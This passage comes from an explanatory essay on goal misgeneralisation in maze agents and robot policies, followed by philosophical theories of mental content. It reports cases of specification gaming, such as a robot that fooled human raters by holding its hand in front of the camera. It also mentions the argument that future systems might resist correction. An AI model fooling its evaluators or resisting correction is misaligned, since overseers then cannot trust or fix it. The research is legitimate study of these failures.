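The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The critic may have assigned high value to the wall, and the actor may have been heading for it too. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

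A value estimate read out of a network may therefore be a poor guide to the goal of its movements. Something similar could happen in robot policies. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports that the internal features of VLAs trained only to copy movements contain information about whether an attempt will succeed. Using this information to choose among movements that π0.5 proposed raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%, though it hardly changed results on a drawer task. π0.5 evidently wasn't making full use of the information, so a policy might well continue with a failing grasp even when its internal features contain signs of the failure.

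### Why a correct reward is not enough

Most of the robot policies tested with pictures and mirrors learned from demonstrations rather than rewards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers them as well. It applies to a system in a new setting if:

- the system is capable of the intended task there
- it does not carry out that task
- what it does instead amounts to performing some other task well.

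As a provisional definition, a system is "capable" of a task if a little fine-tuning or a better prompt would get it to do the task well, whether or not it represents a goal.

In their main example, an agent moved through a simulated 3D world and had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it kept incurring penalties, which it could observe, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which was a capability failure.

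The reward in this example was correct. It did not depend on following anyone, but in training, following the expert meant visiting the spheres in the right order. A reward can score every training outcome correctly and still not determine which of two descriptions of a good outcome the agent will carry over to a new world.

In another of their experiments, even the training games contained evidence against the wrong goal. An agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but earned no direct reward. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

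### When the reward itself is wrong

A faulty reward can produce behaviour that looks similar. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people watch two short clips of a simulated robot and choose the one closer to the goal. The algorithm infers a reward from these choices and trains the robot on it. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the clips.

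In this case a flat image fooled the human judges. They approved of the fake grasp, so training rewarded it, and the robot did what it had been trained to do. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

Similar help would have made no difference to the people who trained the bottle-packing robot, because they steered it to real bottles and every movement they recorded was correct. But the recordings never included a case in which a bottle and a picture of one required different movements.

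To tell the two problems apart, we can ask how the training process would have scored the bad behaviour. The fake grasp would have scored well, and running past the coin would not. The answer isn't always clear. The language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop, and Shah and colleagues couldn't decide which problem it had, because the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness before harmlessness.

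### What each explanation predicts

When a robot reaches for a picture of an object, its policy may have the right goal but mistake the picture for the object. The policy may instead have learned to pursue the object's appearance, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. A third possibility is that the policy is a device that replays a memorised movement.

| Situation | Mistaken perception | Goal defined by appearance | Replayed movement |
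|---|---|---|---|
| After a failed grasp at the picture | Gives up once a closer view or the empty gripper reveals the mistake | Reaches again as long as the picture is visible | Repeats the movement, or goes on to the next step with nothing in the gripper |
| Usual place is empty | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reaches anyway, if the rest of the scene is familiar enough |
| Real object beside the picture | May try the picture first, but ends up at the real object | Goes to whichever looks more like the objects in training | Goes to the usual place, whichever of the two is there |

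A fourth possibility is that the robot's goal is a place, like the corner of the maze. A robot with this goal would behave like one replaying a movement in all three situations, except that it would still find the place from a new starting position.

Mistaken perception differs from an appearance goal only if the policy has some way to tell a picture from an object. If its images are too coarse for that, "get a bottle" and "get what looks like a bottle" describe the same behaviour. Under the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, a policy that could not tell the difference even after some fine-tuning has a capability failure rather than a wrong goal.

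Li and colleagues lean towards this view of DexVLA, since they attribute its problem with photographs to its reliance on two-dimensional vision. A short round of fine-tuning with photographs among the demonstrations would test that view. If DexVLA, still without a depth camera, quickly learned not to reach for photographs, its ordinary images must already have contained enough information to tell them from real objects.

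### Repeated grasps prove little

DexVLA's repeated attempts to pick up the photographed bottle may all come from the same perceptual mistake, if the policy keeps no record of failed grasps. The repetition would be better evidence of a goal based on appearance, or of a replayed movement, if the policy could use earlier failures to correct what it misperceived.

Policies without memory also repeat actions when no picture is involved. In a test in *ActiveArena* (2026), π0.5 had to arrange blocks of different sizes. After placing the medium block, it kept returning to that block instead of looking for the small one. MemER, a policy with memory, moved on to the small block. π0.5 was handling real blocks that belonged to its task, so neither a mistaken perception nor a goal of reaching for pictures explains the repetition.

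Researchers can learn something from a failed grasp only if the policy they test keeps a record of what it has tried. GPT-6 Astra had such a record in the mirror experiments, and it often changed course after hitting the glass. That fits mistaken perception better than the other explanations, but Astra is a general-purpose model that chose its movements step by step, so its behaviour is poor evidence about DexVLA.

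### Evidence for replayed movements

Grasps at empty places are more informative. When researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing or the mangosteen, the arm still closed its gripper where the object used to be. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the salad dressing test that the policy doesn't check whether the object exists before it starts to move. A memorised movement or a goal defined by place would explain these grasps. Mistaken perception or a goal defined by appearance would not, because there was nothing at that spot to mistake for the object.

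He, Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for replay in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025). They used 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position, to train Diffusion Policy, the method that failed all of its photograph trials on the conveyor belt. They then put the cup between those positions, moved it out of the main camera's view, added distracting objects, and gave the policy pictures of a cat and a dog.

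In every case the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training movements. The researchers measured this with a similarity score:

S = 1 − (distance to the closest training movement ÷ distance between the two closest training movements)

A perfect repetition of a demonstration scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. When the cup stood midway between two training positions, the policy's movements closely matched one of the neighbouring demonstrations, whereas a policy that computed where to reach should have scored near 0.5. With very unfamiliar images, the policy produced one or two default movements.

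He and colleagues concluded that the network works like a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and replaying the movement that went with it. To support this, they built an actual lookup table, which performed as well as Diffusion Policy on small datasets.

If a policy responds to a picture of a cat with a cup grasp, it could also reach for a photograph of a bottle without recognising the bottle. So the most plausible explanation of the photograph result for Diffusion Policy is that it was replaying a memorised movement. The photograph could still have influenced the movement by making the scene look more like one training image than another.

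It is less clear whether this extends to DexVLA. The part of DexVLA that generates movements is a variant of Diffusion Policy, but one stage of its training used 100 hours of data from different robots. He and colleagues studied a policy trained on 30 demonstrations, and they expect that much larger datasets may lead to real generalisation.

Replay also can't fully explain π0.5's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' masking experiments showed that it tends to return to the training place but also, more weakly, to follow the object. For such a policy, the useful question is how much each tendency contributes in a given scene.

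### Evidence from mirrors

A mirror puts an object and its image in view at the same time, so it comes closest to the last row of the table. A robot that keeps reaching towards the glass is also unlikely to be replaying a memorised movement, since no demonstration went there.

Liu and colleagues found some signs of this with two mirrors. They compared trials in which the robot touched a mirror with paired trials in which it touched a matte panel in the same position, using only cases where it had succeeded in the original scene. Success rates were higher with the panels, by 29 percentage points for WALL-OSS and 41 for Awomo-0.5. Both surfaces got in the robot's way, but it recovered less often after touching a mirror, which also showed it reflections of objects.

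This favours the two explanations in which the policy responds to how things look, but it doesn't show which of them is right. The evidence is also limited. Liu and colleagues describe the behaviour only as "consistent with" reaching for reflections, and saw no such clear difference in contact behaviour with a single mirror.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have put a real object next to its photograph and recorded which one a robot chooses. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this kind of choice to study simpler agents. It trains them to go to certain objects, then counts how often they select each when given two at once.

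For the bottle-packing robot, three arrangements would be enough to start with.

| Arrangement | Mistaken perception | Goal defined by appearance | Replayed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bottle in the usual place, photograph elsewhere | Either at first, then the real bottle | Either | Real bottle |
| Photograph in the usual place, real bottle elsewhere | Either at first, then the real bottle | Either | Photograph |
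| Both in new places | Either at first, then the real bottle | Either | The empty usual place |

The first arrangement alone would be misleading, because a robot that replays a movement would pick up the real bottle every time and seem to tell it from the picture. After the bottle and the picture were swapped, the same robot would reach towards the picture. Repeating the trials with the arm in a new starting position would then show whether the robot replays a movement or aims for a place.

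To separate mistaken perception from an appearance goal, the researchers need a policy with a memory, for the reasons above, and must give it views that could reveal that the photograph is flat. They could move the wrist camera close to both targets before letting the policy take over. If the policy still reached for the photograph about half the time, and went back to it after failing to grasp it, an appearance goal would be the better explanation, provided that fine-tuning showed the policy could tell the photograph from the real object.

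A real bottle within reach also removes the problem with "low reward". The robot could earn the reward by packing that bottle, so it would give up some reward by going for the picture.

### Is it useful to talk about goals?

In all of these failures, a network gives the wrong output for an unfamiliar input. Image classifiers do that too, and people don't usually say that a classifier has the wrong goal. A sceptic could therefore say that "goal misgeneralisation" is a new name for poor generalisation, one that needlessly attributes intentions to the network.

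Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation a subset of generalisation failures and acknowledge that the idea doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. Orseau and colleagues treat the probability that something is an agent as subjective and dependent on the observer's prior knowledge. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

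The choice of description affects how well we can predict a system. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. A full description of it as a device is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. Similarly, we can predict what the CoinRun agent will do in new levels if we describe it as running to the right-hand end, but not if we say only that it makes errors when the coin moves.

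The risks also differ. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent policy can only cause accidents, while one that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. For example, the agent with the coloured spheres lost far more reward by skilfully following the wrong partner than it would have by standing still, and better navigation would have made it lose more. Shah and colleagues extend the argument to much more powerful future systems, which might resist correction because it would interfere with their goal.

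For today's robot arms the contrast is less sharp, because a heavy arm that blindly replays a movement can also hurt someone. Describing a robot as having a goal is useful when it reaches the same wrong target from new starting positions and around new obstacles. The cup-grasping policy from He and colleagues doesn't meet that standard. We can predict its behaviour better by assuming that it repeats the closest demonstration than by assuming that it has any goal.

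## What decides whether an agent learns colour, shape or some other feature of its goal?

A policy that pursues whatever looks like its target must rely on some part of the target's appearance. If every target in training had the same colour and shape, either feature was enough to identify it, as in the apple example. Researchers have mostly studied this in simple mazes, where they can train hundreds of agents and test whether each one chooses an object with the right colour or one with the right shape.

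### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't rely on location. They then replaced it with two objects, a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (102 trials), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

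If the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, this is goal misgeneralisation. Neural networks may favour colour over shape. One plausible reason is that a single pixel contains its colour, whereas a network has to combine many pixels to work out a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. The causes they found are much more specific to the maze.

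### Objects that vanish when the image shrinks

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze 25 squares wide, each square is then two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that remained covered one to four pixels, too few to show much of a shape.

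Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because the agent often couldn't see the red line at all. A rough calculation suggests the preference was real, though. The gem is visible in 80% of mazes and the line in 50%, so an agent with no preference, which went to whichever object it could see and found one by luck if it saw neither, would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. An agent that always went for a visible gem, and otherwise found either object by luck, would reach the gem first about 90% of the time. The observed 89% is close to that, but in many trials the agent could see only one object.

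### One colour channel at a time

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version, with mazes of 5 by 5 squares, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained in.

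Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes. Here, "prefers" means only that an agent reaches one object first more often than the other. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour can't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

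The likely explanation has to do with how computers store colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network receives these as three separate images, or channels. Pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
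| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using only the red channel or only the green channel. If it uses the green channel, it can't detect a red line, so given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel and differ only in shape, so the same agent may go to the line and seem to prefer shape. The rule "go to the most line-like thing in the green channel" could produce both results.

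To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, because the original textures contained unequal amounts of the three colours. When given a red line and a green line, about equal numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to do so, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

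That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralisation, because these agents had only one channel to learn from. But given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly, and the researchers don't know why.

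### Same recipe, different seed

The agents in each batch differed only in their random seed, and nearly all learned the original task. But when they had to choose between the goal's colour and its shape, some chose colour and others chose shape. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, then tested which object they chose in each of 11 pairs. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated competently. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when each line was visible in only one channel. A third had no colour preference and did well in every test.

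The researchers say such outliers occur in roughly 1 in 500 agents. With one case among 512 agents, the true rate for that particular behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. They also searched a large set of measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. But they measured each preference over 1,000 mazes, so a strong one isn't just noise in the test. If the rate really is 1 in 500, a 95% chance of getting at least one such agent would require training about 1,500, which is feasible for small maze agents but not for large robot policies.

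### Are the preferences consistent?

Brown and Young, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history affects its later choices. The goals were 12 objects: crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal for another 3 million steps. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

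For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 episodes with each pair, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training had required the agents to make sensible choices between such pairs. Brown and Young therefore checked whether the choices were consistent enough to summarise with a single score for each object. If A and B have scores a and b, the agent should choose A with probability

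P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose a red cross has a score of 2, a blue cross 1 and a red ring 0. The agent should choose the red cross over the blue cross with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or 73%. It should also choose the blue cross over the red ring 73% of the time and the red cross over the red ring 88% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third, so no set of scores would fit an agent with haphazard preferences.

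They fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The scores therefore describe the network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations quite compactly, though this doesn't show that the network computes them internally.

### Shape usually outweighed colour

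Among the agents trained in one stage, shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest. The maze walls were also black, which made black a poor cue for finding the goal, so agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead.

The pattern had exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both agents had the same goal colour, network and training method, so changing the goal's shape was enough to reverse which feature mattered more.

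Preferences from early training also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage of training contained neither.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and added less value to the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more after the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. If two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

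### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agents' networks with ten numbers, called latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's score is the sum of its two values.

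The method then simulates training by adjusting these numbers:

1. It computes the goal's score v and the probability p that the agent reaches the goal instead of nothing, which is p = e^v ÷ (1 + e^v).
2. It computes an objective, J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it stops p from approaching 1.
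3. It changes the ten numbers slightly in the direction that increases J fastest, and repeats this 100 times.
4. If there is another stage of training, it continues from the numbers it has reached.

If the maze contains only the goal object, the simulation settles when the score v equals 1 ÷ τ. The researchers fitted τ at 0.698, which gives a score of 1.43, so the modelled agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

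To see how this produces the effects above, suppose that every feature starts with a value of 0, all features gain value equally fast, and training stops when the goal's score reaches 1.4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

At the start of the second stage, a red cross already has a score of 0.7 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.7, which it divides equally between red and cross. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. If this agent has to choose between a blue diamond, which scores 0.7, and a blue cross, which scores 0.35, it chooses the diamond 59% of the time, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

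The full method lets features gain value at different rates, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. A table of 55 numbers controls both effects. With τ and a common starting value, that makes 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents. These included the original 108 and agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

The fitted strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than the diamond but weaker than the cross, which fits the preference for colour in agents trained on the red diamond and for shape in agents trained on the red cross.

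### How well does the method predict?

To find out which parts of the training history matter, Brown and Young compared the method with reduced versions of it. The table shows how often each one correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, again excluding near ties.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.7% |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 87.1% |
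| Last stage only | 77.3% |

Earlier training clearly matters, but its order adds little on average, perhaps because order had a strong effect only when goals shared a feature. The method's accuracy drops to 79% when the comparison includes only the agent's relative preference between the two objects, not how often it reached neither.

The percentages come from the same agents that the researchers used to fit the 57 numbers, but the average error hardly rose for agents whose training histories they had held out. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also made predictions for agents with two stages, with about half the error of guessing that all outcomes were equally likely.

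One weakness is that each training history had only one agent and one seed. Given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, we should be careful about drawing conclusions from any single agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond. Averages over dozens of agents are more reliable. The method also assumes that the values of colour and shape add together, so it couldn't describe an agent that pursues red crosses but ignores other red objects and other crosses.

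### Later training can overwrite early preferences

Preferences for a feature don't always persist. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained image classifiers on ten kinds of object, with an artificial texture laid over each picture. At first, the texture matched the object's class only 10% of the time, so it was useless as a cue. On test pictures in which object and texture disagreed, the networks chose the texture's class only 7% of the time.

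The researchers then continued training the networks on pictures in which texture was a very reliable cue. After one pass through the data, the networks relied on texture 83% of the time, and after 48 passes they always did.

The two studies may have reached different results because their later training differed. When Brown and Young's agents moved on to a new goal, the old one was usually absent, so a leftover preference for it didn't hurt their performance. The image classifiers were given an easy new cue for the same task and had room to improve, since they had correctly identified the object in only 31% of the conflicting pictures. An early preference might therefore last until later training gives the network an easier rule to learn.

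### Why did one maze favour colour and the other shape?

In the yellow-line maze most agents chose colour, while in Brown and Young's mazes shape usually won. Object size may be part of the reason. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to tell a cross from a ring, whereas the original gem and line had only a few pixels each. The colour encoding also differed, because yellow appears in two channels and the agent could ignore one of them. The studies used different networks too. No one has changed these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

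Even within a single study, small changes reversed the preference. Replacing a red line with a green one reversed it for many agents, changing the random seed reversed it for some, and replacing a cross with a diamond reversed it in Brown and Young's example. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general law that networks prefer colour or that they prefer shape. The preference depends on how the image encodes colour, how much detail survives processing, which objects the agent trained on and in what order, and partly on chance.

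### From mazes to robots

The maze agents learned from scratch in a world of simple shapes and flat colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that their results about colour channels might matter only for toy problems, because real images rarely contain colours that use only one or two. Many robot policies also start from pretrained models, which may already be biased towards certain features.

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested three image-and-text models for such preferences in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one test, they showed a model a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. On average, the models went by shape more than colour, and usually more so with pictures than with written descriptions. But the strength of the preference, and sometimes its direction, varied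 between models and tasks. The models learned the new words from the prompt without any change to their parameters, so we can't tell from these results which preferences would remain after training on robot data.

A preference learned in pretraining may be lost if the new data contain a perfect proxy. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on fixed image features, most of them from pretrained networks. In pictures where texture and object conflicted, the classifiers followed texture 5% of the time if it had been useless as a cue in training, and 86% of the time if it had matched the object in every training picture. Robot demonstrations often contain proxies this reliable, such as an object that never changes its colour or place.

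Tests on robots also show no single feature that policies always rely on most. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ACT on 100 simulated demonstrations of putting an object into a container. It succeeded in 99.7% of trials with nothing else on the table. With three other objects of the same colour as the target, it picked up the right one only 39% of the time. With two extra containers of the same shape as the right one, it still picked up the object in 97.5% of trials, but then put it in the right container only 34% of the time. The policy was most easily misled by colour when picking and by shape when placing. Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern is specific to the objects they used.

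π0.5 has confused objects by both features as well. According to *InstructMove* (2026), it went for a yellow lotion bottle when told to find a yellow lemon, and for a cube-shaped object when told to find a "stubby sharpener". In 15 of 18 such failures, the object it lifted shared an obvious feature with the right one. However, the benchmark deliberately includes similar objects, so a robot choosing at random might also have picked many of them.

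Location can matter more than colour or shape. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested three VLAs and three world-action models, including π0.5 and FastWAM. The models performed well when extra objects resembled the target, but failed when a competing object was in the target's usual place. The yellow-line maze could not have shown this because its goal had no usual place.

There is little evidence on whether robot policies vary with the seed as much as maze agents do. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), versions of π0.5 trained with two different seeds had statistically indistinguishable success rates on a real arm. Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable of the policies tested. This may be because the seed determines all the starting weights of a policy trained from scratch, whereas every version of π0.5 starts from the same pretrained model. But the comparison measured only success at the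 trained task. In the mazes, agents that were equally good at reaching the yellow line differed in their preference for the gem, so robots with equal success rates could also have different preferences.

Knowing whether a robot prefers colour or shape also wouldn't tell us whether it can reject a photograph, which keeps both.

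## What would show that a policy has the intended concept?

Suppose that DexVLA, which reached for the photograph of a detergent bottle on the conveyor belt, has an internal state that becomes active when a bottle comes into view and makes the arm reach. Everything that looked like a bottle in training was a bottle, so the state was also active whenever something that looked like one was in view. What makes this state a concept of a bottle, rather than of something that looks like a bottle?

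Philosophers have asked for decades what would show that an animal or a person has a concept. Their theories help to work out what a test for robots would have to show, though they don't supply a ready-made one.

### The disjunction problem

According to the simplest causal theory of content, a mental state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates a problem with this theory. Dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, so the state is about dogs. In poor light, a fox causes the same state. We want to say that the person mistook a fox for a dog, but according to the theory the state is about dogs or foxes, so the person made no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, because the theory always allows a content of the form "A or B", and Jerry Fodor made it famous in 1984.

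In the conveyor belt case, the theory implies that DexVLA's state represents one category that covers both bottles and pictures of bottles. If so, the robot was right about the screen, even though its owners didn't want the result.

Fred Dretske proposed that training fixes the content of a learner's state. A teacher makes sure that the state responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed dogs. After training, the state has the function of detecting dogs, so it is an error if a fox triggers it. Fodor replied that a fox might have triggered the state just as easily on the last day of training, if one had walked past, so the learner has learned "dog or fox" as much as "dog". We can't settle on "dog" because the teacher meant it, since a theory of how thoughts get their content can't take the content of the teacher's thoughts for granted.

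DexVLA fits Fodor's example well, because a photograph shown to it one step before the end of training would presumably have triggered the same reach. Unlike philosophers, engineers can settle what the policy should have learned by saying that they meant bottles, but this doesn't show what it learned.

### What does a frog see when it snaps at a fly?

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat, enough of these things are edible to keep it fed. Is its visual state about food, or about small, dark, moving things?

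On teleological theories, the answer to such questions depends on what the state is for, which usually means what natural selection favoured it for. Fodor objected that selection can't separate two features that always occur together. If every small, dark, moving thing is a fly, then snapping at small, dark, moving things is exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the usual reply, which is that selection depends on causes. A heart always makes a thumping noise when it pumps blood, but only the pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive.

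This works for the heart but not for the frog, because two features of the fly affected what happened. Its look triggered the snap, and its nutrients fed the frog. Ruth Millikan concludes that the frog's state is about frog food, since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Karen Neander concludes that it is about something small, dark and moving, since the frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for doing so. If a frog snaps at a pellet pulled past it, Millikan's view implies that it misperceived the pellet, while Neander's implies that it perceived the pellet correctly even though it got no food.

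### Did training select for bottles?

Training a network is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the parameter changes that improve the score. Whether it can do what natural selection did for the heart depends on how the score is calculated.

Millikan's approach gives a fairly clear answer for reinforcement learning on a real robot. The robot received reward only when a bottle ended up in the box, and a photograph would never have produced any, so bottles explain why training kept the state.

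The answer is much less clear for DexVLA, because it learned from demonstrations. Its training score depended only on how well its movements matched the recorded ones, so a solid bottle and a picture of one would have counted the same if they produced the same camera image. A network could therefore have learned the same movements from pictures of bottles, whereas the frog's ancestors would have starved on a diet of pellets. Real bottles are still part of the explanation, because the person steering the robot needed them to record successful grasps. But that makes the content of the policy's state depend on what its teacher was doing, which is close to the appeal that Fodor ruled out.

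On Neander's approach, the answer depends on whether any part of DexVLA responds to solidity. If none does, training can't have selected the network for responding to solidity, so its state is about a bottle-like appearance, and the reach for the photograph involved no misperception. If some part does, the state might be about solid bottles, and the reach might be a mistake.

The philosopher Karl Bergman argues that we should seriously consider accepting the ambiguity. Some representations may have no determinate content, much as a vague word like "tall" has no exact boundary. This seems a reasonable description of a policy that has only encountered bottles and bottle-like appearances together. There may be no fact about which of the two its state represents until something in the network treats them differently.

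A consistent response also may not reveal what a policy's concept represents. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that a mind could be wrong in the same way every time. For example, if objects turn out to have no colours, all our experiences of colour are mistaken. She objects that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. A robot that reached for every photograph of a bottle could likewise be making the same mistake each time.

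### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution makes no appeal to history. On his theory, a state is about bottles if:

- it is a law that bottles cause the state
- anything else that causes it does so only because bottles do, and not the other way round
- this dependence holds at the present moment, rather than being a fact about how the state arose.

Foxes trigger thoughts of dogs only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering the thought, foxes would stop too, but if people learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop triggering it and dogs still would. The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but their salivation wasn't a thought about food.

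Researchers could try a rough version of this on a robot. They could fine-tune one copy of the policy to ignore photographs and check whether it still reaches for bottles, then fine-tune another copy to ignore bottles and check whether it still reaches for photographs. If the first copy still reached for bottles and the second no longer reached for photographs, that would suggest that reaching for photographs depends on reaching for bottles and not the reverse, as Fodor requires. However, fine-tuning produces a new policy, so the experiment would only indirectly measure the dependence in the original. The result would also depend on which examples the researchers used for fine-tuning.

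Fodor's theory has a deeper problem with robots, because a bottle affects a policy only through a camera image. If the manufacturer changed the packaging, bottles would no longer trigger the state, but images of the old packaging still would. The link from bottle to state depends on the link from image to state, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state is about a pattern in the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for animals and adds that having many images and several senses doesn't solve it. No single link is then basic, so the theory assigns no content.

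Things that a system can't tell apart cause another problem. People once called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" because they couldn't tell the two minerals apart. If jadeite had stopped triggering the thought of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa, so neither mineral's link to the thought depends on the other's in the one-sided way that Fodor requires. Similarly, if a policy with a single fixed camera can't tell a bottle from a good enough photograph of it, its state can't be about bottles in particular.

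No theory of this kind has won general agreement. The philosopher Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that no existing informational or teleological account picks out content as fine-grained as we suppose the content of thoughts to be. But on all of these theories, we can learn very little about which concept a system has from a single response to a single picture. We need to know how the system would respond to other things, or what the internal state behind the response does in the system.

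### Infants, baboons and gorillas

Animals and young children also treat pictures as objects, and we have much more evidence about what else they can do. *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* (DeLoache and colleagues, 1998) reports four studies of how infants handle pictures. Nine-month-olds felt the pictured objects as if they were real and even tried to pick them up off the page, although infants of that age can tell real objects from pictures of them. Babies in both the United States and the Ivory Coast behaved this way.

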